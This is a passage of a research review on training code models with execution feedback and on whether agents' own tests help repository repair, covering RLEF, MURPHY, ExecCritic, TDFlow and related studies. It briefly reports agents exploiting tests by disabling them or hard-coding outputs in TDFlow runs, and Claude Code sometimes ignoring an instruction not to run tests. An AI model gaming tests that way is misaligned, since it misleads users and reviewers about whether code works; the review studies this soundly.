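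They also trained a separate repair model on 1.48 million failed programs, each paired with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem. Together with the 8B model trained on single programs, it solved 12.6% of the test problems. A random correct solution may use a completely different approach from the failed program, so these pairs may have taught the model to replace programs more than to repair them.

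Supervised training might do better with other examples, because the successful episodes came from a model that was poor at repair and training covered only the last response in each. Still, the experiment shows that training on many successful episodes is no substitute for letting the model try repairs and rewarding the ones that work.

### Multi-turn training since RLEF

RLEF's scores are no longer impressive, and its training took a lot of compute, with the 70B model needing 2,304 GPUs for about 20 hours. Later methods have mostly tried to get a similar effect with less compute, using small models. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) uses a learned verifier, a second model that scores programs, to choose what the first model learns from. With one program picked at random at each turn, this raised a 1B Llama model from 23.0% to 31.5% on HumanEval, but an 8B model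 only from 57.9% to 59.1%.

*MURPHY* (2025) starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's second network. GRPO has the model write a group of programs for the same prompt and compares each program's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage(u) = (r(u) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Ordinary GRPO judges each program in isolation. A failed program gets a low reward even if its failure message led straight to a correct repair. *MURPHY* changes this by building a tree. The model writes eight programs, and each one's reward is the share of tests that it passes. Every program that fails a test goes back into a prompt with its failure messages, and the model writes eight revisions of it. The reward of the best revision then passes back to the original program:

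r̃(v) = max( r(v), the largest r̃(u) among the revisions u of v ).

Suppose a first program passes two of ten tests, so its own reward is 0.2. If one of its revisions passes all ten, the first program's reward becomes 1. GRPO then compares the eight revisions with each other. The model wrote all eight in response to the same failure messages, so the comparison favours whichever revision worked best.

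Under this rule, a wrong program with one successful revision out of eight also gets as much credit as a program that was right at once. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics processors, says that rewarding only the final or best program risks encouraging weak first programs that rely on feedback. It therefore bases its reward mainly on the first program and treats later repairs as a supplement.

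Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, avoid long episodes by training the model on one response at a time. They had small Qwen3 models attempt 4,500 competition problems and turned the attempts into about 4,200 revision prompts. About two thirds of these prompts show a wrong program with a failed test, and the rest ask the model to check a program without giving any test result. The model trains on the revision prompts together with the original problems.

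Both papers report scores for the first program and the final one, so readers can see where training helped. All scores in the table are percentages. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent competition problems. *MURPHY* allowed three attempts on HumanEval and MBPP and five on LiveCodeBench, and Fu and colleagues allowed 16.

| Source | Model and benchmark | First program, untrained | Final program, untrained | First program, trained | Final program, trained |
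|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MURPHY* | Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| *MURPHY* | Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 43.5 | 53.9 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| *MURPHY* | OLMo-2 7B, MBPP | 19.9 | 29.6 | 29.3 | 39.7 |
| *MURPHY* | Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v6, medium | 45.3 | 61.7 | 51.1 | 67.6 |
| *MURPHY* | Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v6, hard | 10.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-2507, LiveCodeBench v5 | 62.7 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 76.0 |
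| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-2507, LiveCodeBench v6 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 67.8 |

In most rows, the trained model has all or nearly all of its lead on the first program. On the medium LiveCodeBench problems, for example, the trained Qwen3-4B leads by 5.8 points before any feedback and by 5.9 points after five attempts. Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP is the clear exception, with a lead that grows from 1.2 to 8.1 points.

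The models may still have learned something about repair. A model that writes better first programs has fewer problems left to repair, and these are probably harder. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model's gain from repair was about 12% of the problems it had first failed, compared with 9% for the untrained model. But better repair seems to account for less of the improvement than better first programs.

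The method of assigning credit matters. When OLMo-2 7B was trained with a simpler multi-turn version of GRPO, which gives every program in an episode the final program's reward, its HumanEval score after three attempts fell from 46.0% to 41.9%. With the tree, it rose to 52.2%. But both versions used feedback, and *MURPHY* has no control in which the messages are missing or false. During training, the same tests supply both the feedback and the reward, although the evaluation uses hidden tests to score the final programs.

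Fu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same 4,500 problems but no revision prompts. On LiveCodeBench v5, the model trained with revision prompts scored 70.4% with its first program, against 67.0% for the ordinary version. This suggests that practising repair helps a model to avoid mistakes in the first place, but the revision prompts also nearly doubled the training data.

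The reward function had a bigger effect. Fu and colleagues replace RLEF's all-or-nothing reward with (k/n)², where n is the number of tests and k is the number the program passes before its first failure. A program that first fails on the fifth of ten tests gets 0.16. With an all-or-nothing reward and the same revision prompts, the first-program score was only 64.2%.

The trained model also made up to 16 attempts, either starting afresh until a program passed the visible tests or retrying with its earlier programs and their failures in the prompt. Starting afresh scored 74.3% on LiveCodeBench v5 and 64.7% on v6, while retrying scored 74.4% and 64.3%. So even after training on failure messages, the model gained almost nothing from having them in the prompt. However, the retry prompts contained the whole history, while the training prompts contained only the latest attempt, which may have put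 retrying at a disadvantage. The scaffold in the table, which scored higher, also makes the model recheck programs that already pass the visible tests, and much of its advantage depends on this rechecking.

### Does the model need to run the tests?

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) returned to CodeContests with a stronger model, Meta's CWM. They trained it on an RLEF-style loop with one repair per episode and on predicting what a program will print for a given input. On the combined validation and test problems, the trained model solved 65.3% with real execution feedback and up to ten turns. The released version of CWM solved 49.0% with one program, and CWM after ordinary reinforcement learning solved 60.8%. Most of the improvement again came from training on the problems, and the models weren't compared at equal budgets.

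The trained model could also supply its own feedback by predicting its program's output for each visible test, without running it, and comparing the prediction with the expected output. In one problem, the task is to decide whether typing a string, with some letters replaced by backspace presses, can produce another string. The model's first program treated backspace as impossible when nothing had been typed yet. The model worked through the visible test in words and predicted the answer "NO" in every case. Some of the expected answers were "YES", so it corrected the rule.

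With predicted feedback, CWM's score rose 5.4 points, from 57.8% for first programs to 63.2% for final ones, compared with a gain of 7.5 points with real execution. The visible tests were in the prompt from the start, so the model could already check its program against them, and the loop mostly made it do so. Real execution should matter more when a model can't predict the result, for instance when a program is too slow.

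The first-program score of 57.8% is also three points below the 60.8% from ordinary reinforcement learning. This fits the concern in *MusaCoder* about weak first programs, although the extra training task could be responsible too. Picking the best of ten independent programs, using the model's own predictions for the visible tests, still scored higher than up to ten turns of repair. Maimon and colleagues suggest that the model keeps fixing one program when it should try another approach. Repair took less computation, however, because it used only 3.3 turns on average.

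*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) reports a test closer to a placebo trial, on very small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for these models. One adapter learned from real errors, and a placebo adapter learned from errors matched to the wrong tasks. The models then had four attempts at each of a set of problems they had previously failed. They passed the visible tests on 8 problems with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo. These numbers are too small to show that the three conditions are equal, and the training used only a few hundred examples and no reinforcement learning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on errors has learned from the errors' content.

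All these experiments used short, self-contained problems, whereas *ExecCritic* (2026) trains models to revise code in real repositories in response to test outcomes.

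## Do repository agents fix more issues when they write and run tests?

The problems in the training experiments came with visible tests, but issues in real repositories usually don't. An agent therefore has to write its own test to check a fix, which takes time and tokens.

Two experiments varied how much agents tested while keeping the model fixed. In both, agents resolved about as many issues with less testing as with more, but neither experiment was large enough to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points. Agents that receive correct tests from people do much better.

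### How an agent works on a repository

Mini-swe-agent is a scaffold from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, and its core is about 100 lines of Python. The model's only tool is the bash command line, which it uses to read files, edit them and run tests, so it decides whether and when to test. The default prompt's only sentence about testing recommends testing edge cases.

SWE-bench uses this scaffold to compare models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by human annotators. Each task has an issue report and a snapshot of one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent submits a patch, a set of code changes, and hidden tests check that it fixes the issue and doesn't break anything else.

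*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two runs on one of these tasks, both using SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-swe-agent. A formatting function in the web framework Django was losing precision on decimal numbers, and the correct fix changes one line. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, ran several checks and submitted a correct patch. GPT-4 found the right file but made 28 syntax errors while editing it, never ran the project's tests, and failed. The runs were about the same length, at 37 and 36 actions.

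Claude 4 Sonnet's only edit was already correct, so the checks that followed did not affect the result. Reproducing the bug first may have helped, or Claude 4 Sonnet may just be better at programming.

### Models that write more tests

Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written tests by analysing 5,000 mini-swe-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of these runs, six models each worked on the same 500 tasks with the default prompt.

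| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file (%) | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

Of the six models, the three that most often wrote tests resolved the fewest issues. GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file, yet came within three points of the top model. So a model can do well without writing test files, but this comparison can't show whether writing them helps, because the models differ in many other ways.

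GPT-5.2 did run some tests, averaging 2.0 test runs per task in mini-swe-agent, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 10.5. These figures are from *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used public records of agents' work and counted test runs of any kind, including runs of the project's existing tests.

Comparing a model's successes with its failures doesn't show whether testing helps either. Chen and colleagues found that, among runs that created test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times for unresolved issues and 4.82 times for resolved ones. This doesn't mean that testing is harmful, because hard issues produce more failed attempts, and each one is a reason to test again.

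Mehtiyev and Assunção show that comparing successful runs with failed ones can be very misleading. They studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by between 14% and 112%, but this comparison mixes easy tasks with hard ones. When they instead compared different agents on the same task, which mixes strong agents with weak ones, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6.

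Across the 19 agents, those that spent a larger share of their steps checking their work tended to resolve more issues, with a correlation of 0.50. But Trae with the Doubao model resolved 78% while spending almost no steps on checks. The correlation could arise because checking helps agents resolve issues, or because the developers of strong models also train them to check. Separating these explanations requires varying the amount of testing while keeping the model fixed.

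### Asking for more or fewer test files

Chen and colleagues used prompts to change whether the models wrote tests. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts. The second column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the model started or stopped writing test files as asked. The interval is the 95% confidence interval for the change in resolution rate, in percentage points.

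| Model and request | Behaviour changed (%) | Resolved before | Resolved after | Interval | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2 | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8 | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, don't | 68.0 | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, don't | 74.6 | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

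The changes in resource use are statistically significant for every model except Gemini, but none of the changes in resolved issues is. Kimi made 35% fewer calls to the model and used half as many input tokens. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output tokens and resolved the same number of issues as before, gaining 27 and losing 27. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, so these gains and losses may be due to chance.

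The experiment measures only the value of new test files, because the models could still run the project's existing tests and check things with short commands. It therefore doesn't show that tests in general make no difference. The intervals also leave room for a real loss from not writing new test files, as large as 6.4 points for Kimi, which would matter to anyone choosing an agent. Both models that were told to stop writing test files did slightly worse, as one would expect if the files help a little.

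DeepSeek's results also hint at this. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it failed to fix 49 issues it had fixed before and fixed 28 it had not. Part of that loss is probably a selection effect, however. DeepSeek had originally failed most of the tasks on which it wrote no test file, so the tasks where it did write one include a disproportionate share of its successes. Some of those successes were lucky, and a few would be lost on a second try under any prompt.

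The "before" runs came from a public leaderboard, and some used an older release of the scaffold or a different route to the model than the "after" runs. Chen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences between the "before" and "after" runs to the prompts alone.

### Taking away test runs

Lin and colleagues went further and tried to stop agents from running tests at all. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The tasks were the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. In the restricted condition, they prompted the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the environment lacked the software needed to run the project. The agent could still read the whole repository. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

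| Agent | Lite, restricted | Lite, free | Verified, restricted | Verified, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex | 74 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode | 7 | 6 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents scored 1.25 points higher on average when they could run tests freely, but no difference in the table is statistically significant. Restricting test runs cut Claude Code's token use by 56–62% and its running time by about half. The savings for Codex were much smaller.

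Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, but it got only about 0.4 usable test results per task, compared with about five when it could run tests freely. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands on the Verified tasks, Claude Code resolved 63 issues instead of 67.

With 100 tasks per comparison, a four-point gap could easily be either chance or a real effect. Only Codex's result on Verified was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. Testing also didn't seem to help more on complicated bugs. Claude Code did better without testing on the 13 Verified tasks whose reference fix changes at least four separate places in the code, but 13 tasks are far too few to support a conclusion.

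The agents may also have memorized some of the fixes, which would make tests look less useful than they are on new code. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code submitted identical patches in the two conditions on 24% of tasks and Codex on 1%, so the agents probably weren't reproducing memorized fixes word for word. They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates SWE-bench Verified, but that data may still include the fixes, because the benchmark consists of issues that developers had already fixed in public.

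### Why an agent's own tests add so little

Many patches don't need a test. The commercial agents finished between 54% and 66% of their tasks with a single edit, whether or not they could run code. On the issues they resolved both with and without running code, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in each condition, so running the code to reproduce the bug didn't help them find it.

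An agent's tests often fail to reveal that its patch is wrong. On issues that an agent failed to fix in both conditions, at least one test the agent chose passed after an edit in 81% of Claude Code's runs and all of Codex's, counting only runs in which the agent checked its patch. The patch and the test can share the same mistake, as in the median example. OpenCode had a more basic problem, since any test passed in only 11% of its failed runs with such checks.

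The same weakness appears when agents build new features. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents add to the same code in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new feature, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no reliable link between running the repository's existing test suite and avoiding the faults it calls "silent misses".

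Many of the files that Chen and colleagues counted as tests are also not well suited to catching errors. A test normally contains assertions, which fail if a condition is false. The five models that wrote enough files to study used more print statements than assertions. On resolved issues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task. Print statements show the model what the code does, but they don't fail when the result is wrong, so the model has to judge the result itself.

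How an agent writes its tests may therefore matter more than how many it writes. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a scaffold that makes the model work out inputs and expected outputs before it writes a test. On a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the full system resolved 68% of issues, while a version that skipped this step but still wrote and ran tests resolved 61%.

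### Tests written by people

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the tests that SWE-bench normally hides. It splits the work among specialised agents. One reads the issue, the failing tests and their error messages, and proposes a patch. The system then runs all the tests on the patch. For each test that still fails, another agent steps through the code with a debugger and writes a report on the cause. The first agent uses these reports to propose a new patch, for up to ten rounds.

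With the human-written tests, TDFlow resolved 94.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it could run. It resolved 68.0% with model-written tests (the paper's introduction gives 69.8%). The infrastructure couldn't handle 45 of the 500 tasks, and counting those as failures would lower the 94.3% to about 86%.

This 26-point gap is much larger than any difference in the two experiments on agents' own testing, but it measures the effect of giving agents human-written tests. The same tests also judged the patch, so there were no hidden tests to detect overfitting. Human-written tests can also supply details missing from the issue report, and an agent that has them can stop once they pass.

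The main safeguard against test exploitation was a manual review, in which three trained programmers checked all 800 runs on Verified and Lite against a list of signs such as disabled tests and hard-coded outputs. They found seven cases, three on Verified and four on Lite, which Han and colleagues counted as failures. The number was low partly because the agents couldn't change the test files and had no general command line. The review would also tend to miss patches that unintentionally work only for the tested inputs.

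Results depended on the system as well as the tests. TDFlow resolved 88.8% of issues on SWE-bench Lite. Han and colleagues gave the same kind of tests to four other systems, all running GPT-4.1, and these resolved between 47.8% and 61.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, removing TDFlow's debugging agents lowered its score from 94.3% to 87.2%, so part of its success comes from better diagnosis of failures.

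Whether a person or a model writes the tests doesn't seem to matter much, as long as the tests are correct. TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the tasks where every generated test was a fail-to-pass test. Those may well have been the easier tasks, since a model that can write correct tests for an issue has probably understood it. But *ExecCritic* kept the tasks and the repair agent fixed, and the agent resolved 61.2% of them without generated tests, 57.3% with poor ones and 65.3% with better ones.

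## What happens when the tests in the loop are wrong or incomplete?

A repair loop treats a failed test as evidence of a bug and stops when all the tests pass. A correct program can fail a test whose expected output is wrong, and the agent may then break the program to make that test pass. The loop can also stop too soon, because a faulty program can pass the suite if no test covers the inputs that trigger its bug.

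Tests that reject correct code can make an agent perform worse than it would with no tests, though this has happened mainly with weaker or older models. Tests that accept incorrect code mostly cause the agent to miss improvements it could still have made.

### The two errors

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that contains both errors. The task is to write a function that shifts the digits of a number to the right, moving digits that fall off the end to the front. If the shift is larger than the number of digits, the function should return the digits in reverse order.

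The task's reversal rule says to reverse the digits when the shift is larger than the number of digits. One of the model's own tests ignores this rule, shifting 12345 by 6 and expecting 51234. The model's program correctly returns 54321, so it fails the test. The program's actual bug is that it also reverses the digits when the shift equals the number of digits. The other two tests in the example use shifts of 0 and 2, so they can't reveal it. An agent that trusted the failed test might delete the reversal rule. All three tests would then pass, but the function would be wrong for shifts larger than the number of digits.

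Generating tests that are correct and also expose bugs is hard. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* that a useful generated test needs both an input that makes the faulty program fail and the correct output for that input. The inputs most likely to expose a bug are often edge cases, where a model is also more likely to get the expected output wrong. The model is more likely to be right about an easy input, but that input may not expose the bug. In one of their examples, a function should find the next palindrome after a given number but works only for multiples of 10, so a test on 120 passes and a test on 123 exposes the bug.

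Incomplete tests occur on real repositories too. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), in which a model writes both tests and patches, describes a Django task where the generated test checked only one of the two places in the code that needed testing, and a wrong patch passed it. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, the generated test didn't check a mathematical property that the correct fix has to preserve.

### Debugging with a model's own tests

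Chen and colleagues had four models from 2024 write a program and ten tests for each problem. On HumanEval, 85–90% of the tests' expected outputs were correct, but only 45–59% of the ten-test suites had no wrong output. The loop ends only when every test passes, so one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program.

GPT-4o got 89.8% of individual test outputs right, and 59.1% of its ten-test suites were fully correct. If its errors were spread at random, only 0.898¹⁰ ≈ 34% of the suites would be fully correct, so the errors must cluster on certain problems. Presumably these include problems that it misunderstood, where its program is also likely to be wrong.

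The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. The first was only a verdict that the program was wrong. The second added the test's input with the expected and actual outputs, or an error message. The third gave the model the test's input and the values of the program's variables before and after each block of code, but no expected output or verdict, so the model had to decide for itself whether the program was right.

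The table shows the percentage of problems solved after two rounds of debugging, as judged by the benchmarks' own tests.

| Benchmark and model | First program | Verdict only | Failure details | Runtime values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval+, Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
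| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

On HumanEval+, debugging from test outcomes lowered every tested model's score. Failure details lowered scores more than a pass/fail result alone, probably because they include the wrong expected output, which the model can then build into its program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly ten points this way.

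Giving the models runtime values avoided most of the harm. Runtime values rely on a generated test's input, which is more reliable than its expected output. The models' test inputs for HumanEval were valid at least 94% of the time. But the gains over the first program were small. On HumanEval+, 0.6 points is a single problem, and Claude still lost 1.8 points. GPT-4o also did better on LiveCodeBench with only a pass/fail verdict than with runtime values. The experiment had no condition in which the model rechecked its program without execution feedback, so some of the gains may come from rechecking.

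The verdicts did help GPT-4o on harder problems. Its score on LiveCodeBench's medium problems rose from 33.1% to 41.1% after one round with verdicts, although Llama gained almost nothing. The next table shows how GPT-4o's first programs did on its own tests. The first four columns are percentages of all problems at each difficulty level. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of rejected programs that were correct.

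| Difficulty | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 87 |
| Medium | 5.1 | 28.0 | 64.6 | 2.3 | 30 |
| Hard | 0.0 | 6.0 | 91.4 | 2.6 | 6 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the opposite pattern for medium and hard problems, but it contradicts the paper's own chart.)

GPT-4o's tests rejected 63% of the correct programs on easy problems and every correct program on hard ones. Their verdicts were still right more often on hard problems, but only because nearly all the programs there were wrong. A loop based on unreliable tests is therefore most dangerous when the model would probably have succeeded without it.

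GPT-4o kept most of its correct programs when the feedback marked them as wrong, and its score on easy problems stayed at about 90% with verdicts. Llama was easier to mislead. One round of feedback with failure details lowered its score on easy problems from 72.3% to 56.6%.

These results are less favourable to generated tests than Reflexion's results on HumanEval. Chen and colleagues argue that Reflexion used the benchmark's hidden tests to decide when to repair a program, which would prevent wrong generated tests from triggering changes to correct programs.

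Prasad and colleagues use two safeguards against unreliable tests. The model predicts the expected output for each input eight times, and they keep a test only if more than half of the predictions agree. The model then debugs from one failed test, but keeps its edit only if the program passes more tests in the full generated suite than before.

With these safeguards and a model trained to write tests, Qwen2.5 7B's repair rate on a set of 170 difficult faulty programs was 12.9 percentage points higher than without tests. Voting removes occasional calculation errors, but it can't be relied on to correct a misunderstanding of the task, because the model may make the same mistake in most of its eight predictions.

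### When a patch and its test share a misreading

An agent that writes both a patch and a test in one episode bases both on the same reading of the issue. Suppose a bug occurs only when a function receives an empty list, and the agent doesn't notice this. It fixes the function for ordinary lists and tests it on an ordinary list, so the test passes but the bug remains. *ExecCritic* uses this example to explain why asking the agent for more tests may not help, since the agent can overlook the same things in the tests that it overlooked in the patch.

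Buggy code can also mislead whoever writes the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this with 11 models and 318 Java methods that had known bugs and fixes. One of the methods was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even when Java stored them as different types. The buggy version returned false for "abc" stored as two types, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring it to return false.

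When the models were given buggy code to write tests for, 3.84% of their tests passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one, which means those tests expected the buggy behaviour. When the models were given the fixed code, 0.46% did. Working from the buggy code also cut the share of tests that caught the bug from 8.51% to 2.98%. The percentages are small partly because many tests exercise behaviour that the bug doesn't affect.

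The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests when given fixed code also tended to write the most bug-confirming tests when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90, so more capable models were not safer.

The models wrote better tests when they couldn't see the code. Zhao and colleagues had each model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. The share of bug-confirming tests fell to 2.69%, and that of bug-catching tests rose to 4.50%. Most of this benefit disappeared when the models could see the code as well as the description. The effect may be weaker for an agent working on an issue, because the agent has an issue report describing what is wrong with the code, which the models in this experiment lacked.

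Having a model write tests in a fresh conversation can also separate them from the patch. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services from written specifications and tested its own work. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the first one's conversation or tests, wrote a second set of tests, first from the specification and then from the code as well. The researchers ran both sets on versions of the services containing 46 faults that they or other models had inserted.

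The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the second copy's tests caught 95.4%. Tests from GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, also caught 85.1%. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at this job. Still, the result fits a warning in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) that models with different names may share training sources and interpretations, so using two of them doesn't guarantee independent errors.

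All of Sonnet 5.5's programs passed the hidden tests, so it had read the specifications correctly, but its own tests were incomplete. For example, it correctly tied a payment's retry key to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. The experiment therefore shows that a fresh conversation produces more thorough tests, but not that it prevents the code and tests from sharing a misreading.

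It also offers some evidence that a strong model can receive bad test feedback without breaking its programs. A fault in the researchers' software made 282 valid tests fail on every program. The builder received some of these failures as feedback, yet none of its programs became incorrect. In one case it replied that the error came from the way the software called the tests, and left its program unchanged. However, this kind of error is easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong expected output.

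### Separate agents for testing and repair

*ExecCritic*, published in September 2026, splits the work between a test agent and a repair agent. An episode runs as follows.

1. The test agent reads the issue and the original code. It submits a test, the command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour that the test checks. It never sees the repair agent's work.
2. The scaffold runs the test on the original code, where it must fail because of the code's behaviour and not because of a setup problem. The test agent has up to five tries. The scaffold freezes the first test that qualifies, so nobody can change it later.
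3. The repair agent writes a patch without any feedback from the test.
4. The scaffold runs the frozen test on the patch. If the test passes, the scaffold submits the patch immediately.
5. If the test fails, the repair agent reads the output, though not the test's code, and revises its patch. It may revise up to five times, and it may submit a patch that still fails if it thinks the test is wrong. After the fifth revision, the scaffold submits the latest patch whatever the result.

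If no test qualifies, the scaffold submits the first patch. The benchmark's hidden tests then judge the final patch.

A Django task shows how the loop can catch a mistake. The code had to reject an argument of the wrong type, but the repair agent's first patch checked the type only if the argument counted as true in Python. An empty list counts as false, so the patch didn't check it. The frozen test failed because it used an empty list and required an error. After seeing the failure, the repair agent changed the condition to check any value except `None`, and the new patch passed.

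The rule in step 2 removes tests that confirm the original bug, the kind Zhao and colleagues counted. But a test that demands the wrong behaviour can also fail on the original code, so the rule can miss it. To measure how often the tests were valid, the researchers also ran them on the reference fix, without telling either agent the result. They counted a test as valid if it was fail-to-pass, meaning that it failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix.

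The next table shows how different tests affect the same repair agent, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-35B, before any extra training. GPT-5.6-sol is an OpenAI model from June 2026. The last column is the average of three repair runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of tests | Issues with a valid test (%) | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2 | 64.1 |
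| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8 | 65.3 |
| The benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | 100 | 69.4 |

Only the tests changed, so this is good evidence that test quality determines whether feedback helps or harms. However, each source wrote tests for each issue only once, and the three repair runs reused them, so the averages don't show how much the results would vary with a new set of tests.

The design also shows that the loss came from tests rejecting correct patches. If a test wrongly accepts the repair agent's first patch, the scaffold submits that patch, as it would without tests, so the score stays the same. The score can fall below 61.2% only if a test rejects a correct first patch and the repair agent then replaces it with a wrong one. The net loss was 3.9 points, so this must have happened on at least about 20 of the 500 issues in an average run. The prompt did say that the test might be wrong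 and that the repair agent could submit anyway.

Some of the 78% of issues outside the 22.2% had no qualifying test, so the repair agent received no feedback on them rather than misleading feedback. Even a valid test can miss part of what the issue requires. GPT-5.6-sol's share of issues with valid tests was 26 percentage points higher than the trained Qwen model's, but the repair agent's resolution rate was only 1.2 points higher with GPT-5.6-sol's tests.

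The 69.4% in the last row is less clean than the other results because, as with TDFlow, the tests that provided the feedback also helped determine the score.

### Valid tests that cover too little

GPT-5.6-sol also benefited from feedback when it did the repairs itself, but much less on one benchmark than on the other.

| Benchmark | No tests (%) | GPT-5.6-sol's own tests (%) | Benchmark's fail-to-pass tests (%) |
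|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |

On Verified, the generated tests produced about half the gain that the benchmark's own tests did. On Pro, they produced a gain of 0.7 points out of a possible 11.8.

*ExecCritic* suggests that coverage is the reason. Its test agent writes tests for one behaviour per issue, and Pro's tasks seem to require more behaviours. The median task has three fail-to-pass tests on Pro and one on Verified, and the means are 14.43 and 3.03. A patch that handles only the tested behaviour passes, and the scaffold submits it at once, even if the rest of the issue is unsolved.

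This explanation is plausible but unproven. The number of tests is only a rough measure of how much a task requires, because ten tests may check one behaviour with different inputs. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways. The paper reports the share of valid tests for Verified but not for Pro, so GPT-5.6-sol's tests on Pro may have been wrong more often than those on Verified, as well as too narrow.

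Pro's own tests may also make the possible gain look too large. In some of the broken tasks that OpenAI found, the tests are too strict, and an agent could learn from their feedback about requirements that no one could have worked out from the issue. A better experiment would keep the tasks fixed and let the test agent write tests for one behaviour, then two, then all of them.

### Training a better test writer

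The trained Qwen test agent first imitated 5,000 examples of test writing by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised its share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%, and doubling the number of examples did not raise it further. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 62.2%.

The reward for this second stage counts both kinds of test error. The training software runs each generated test on up to eight patches already known to be correct or wrong, and calculates

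balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail).

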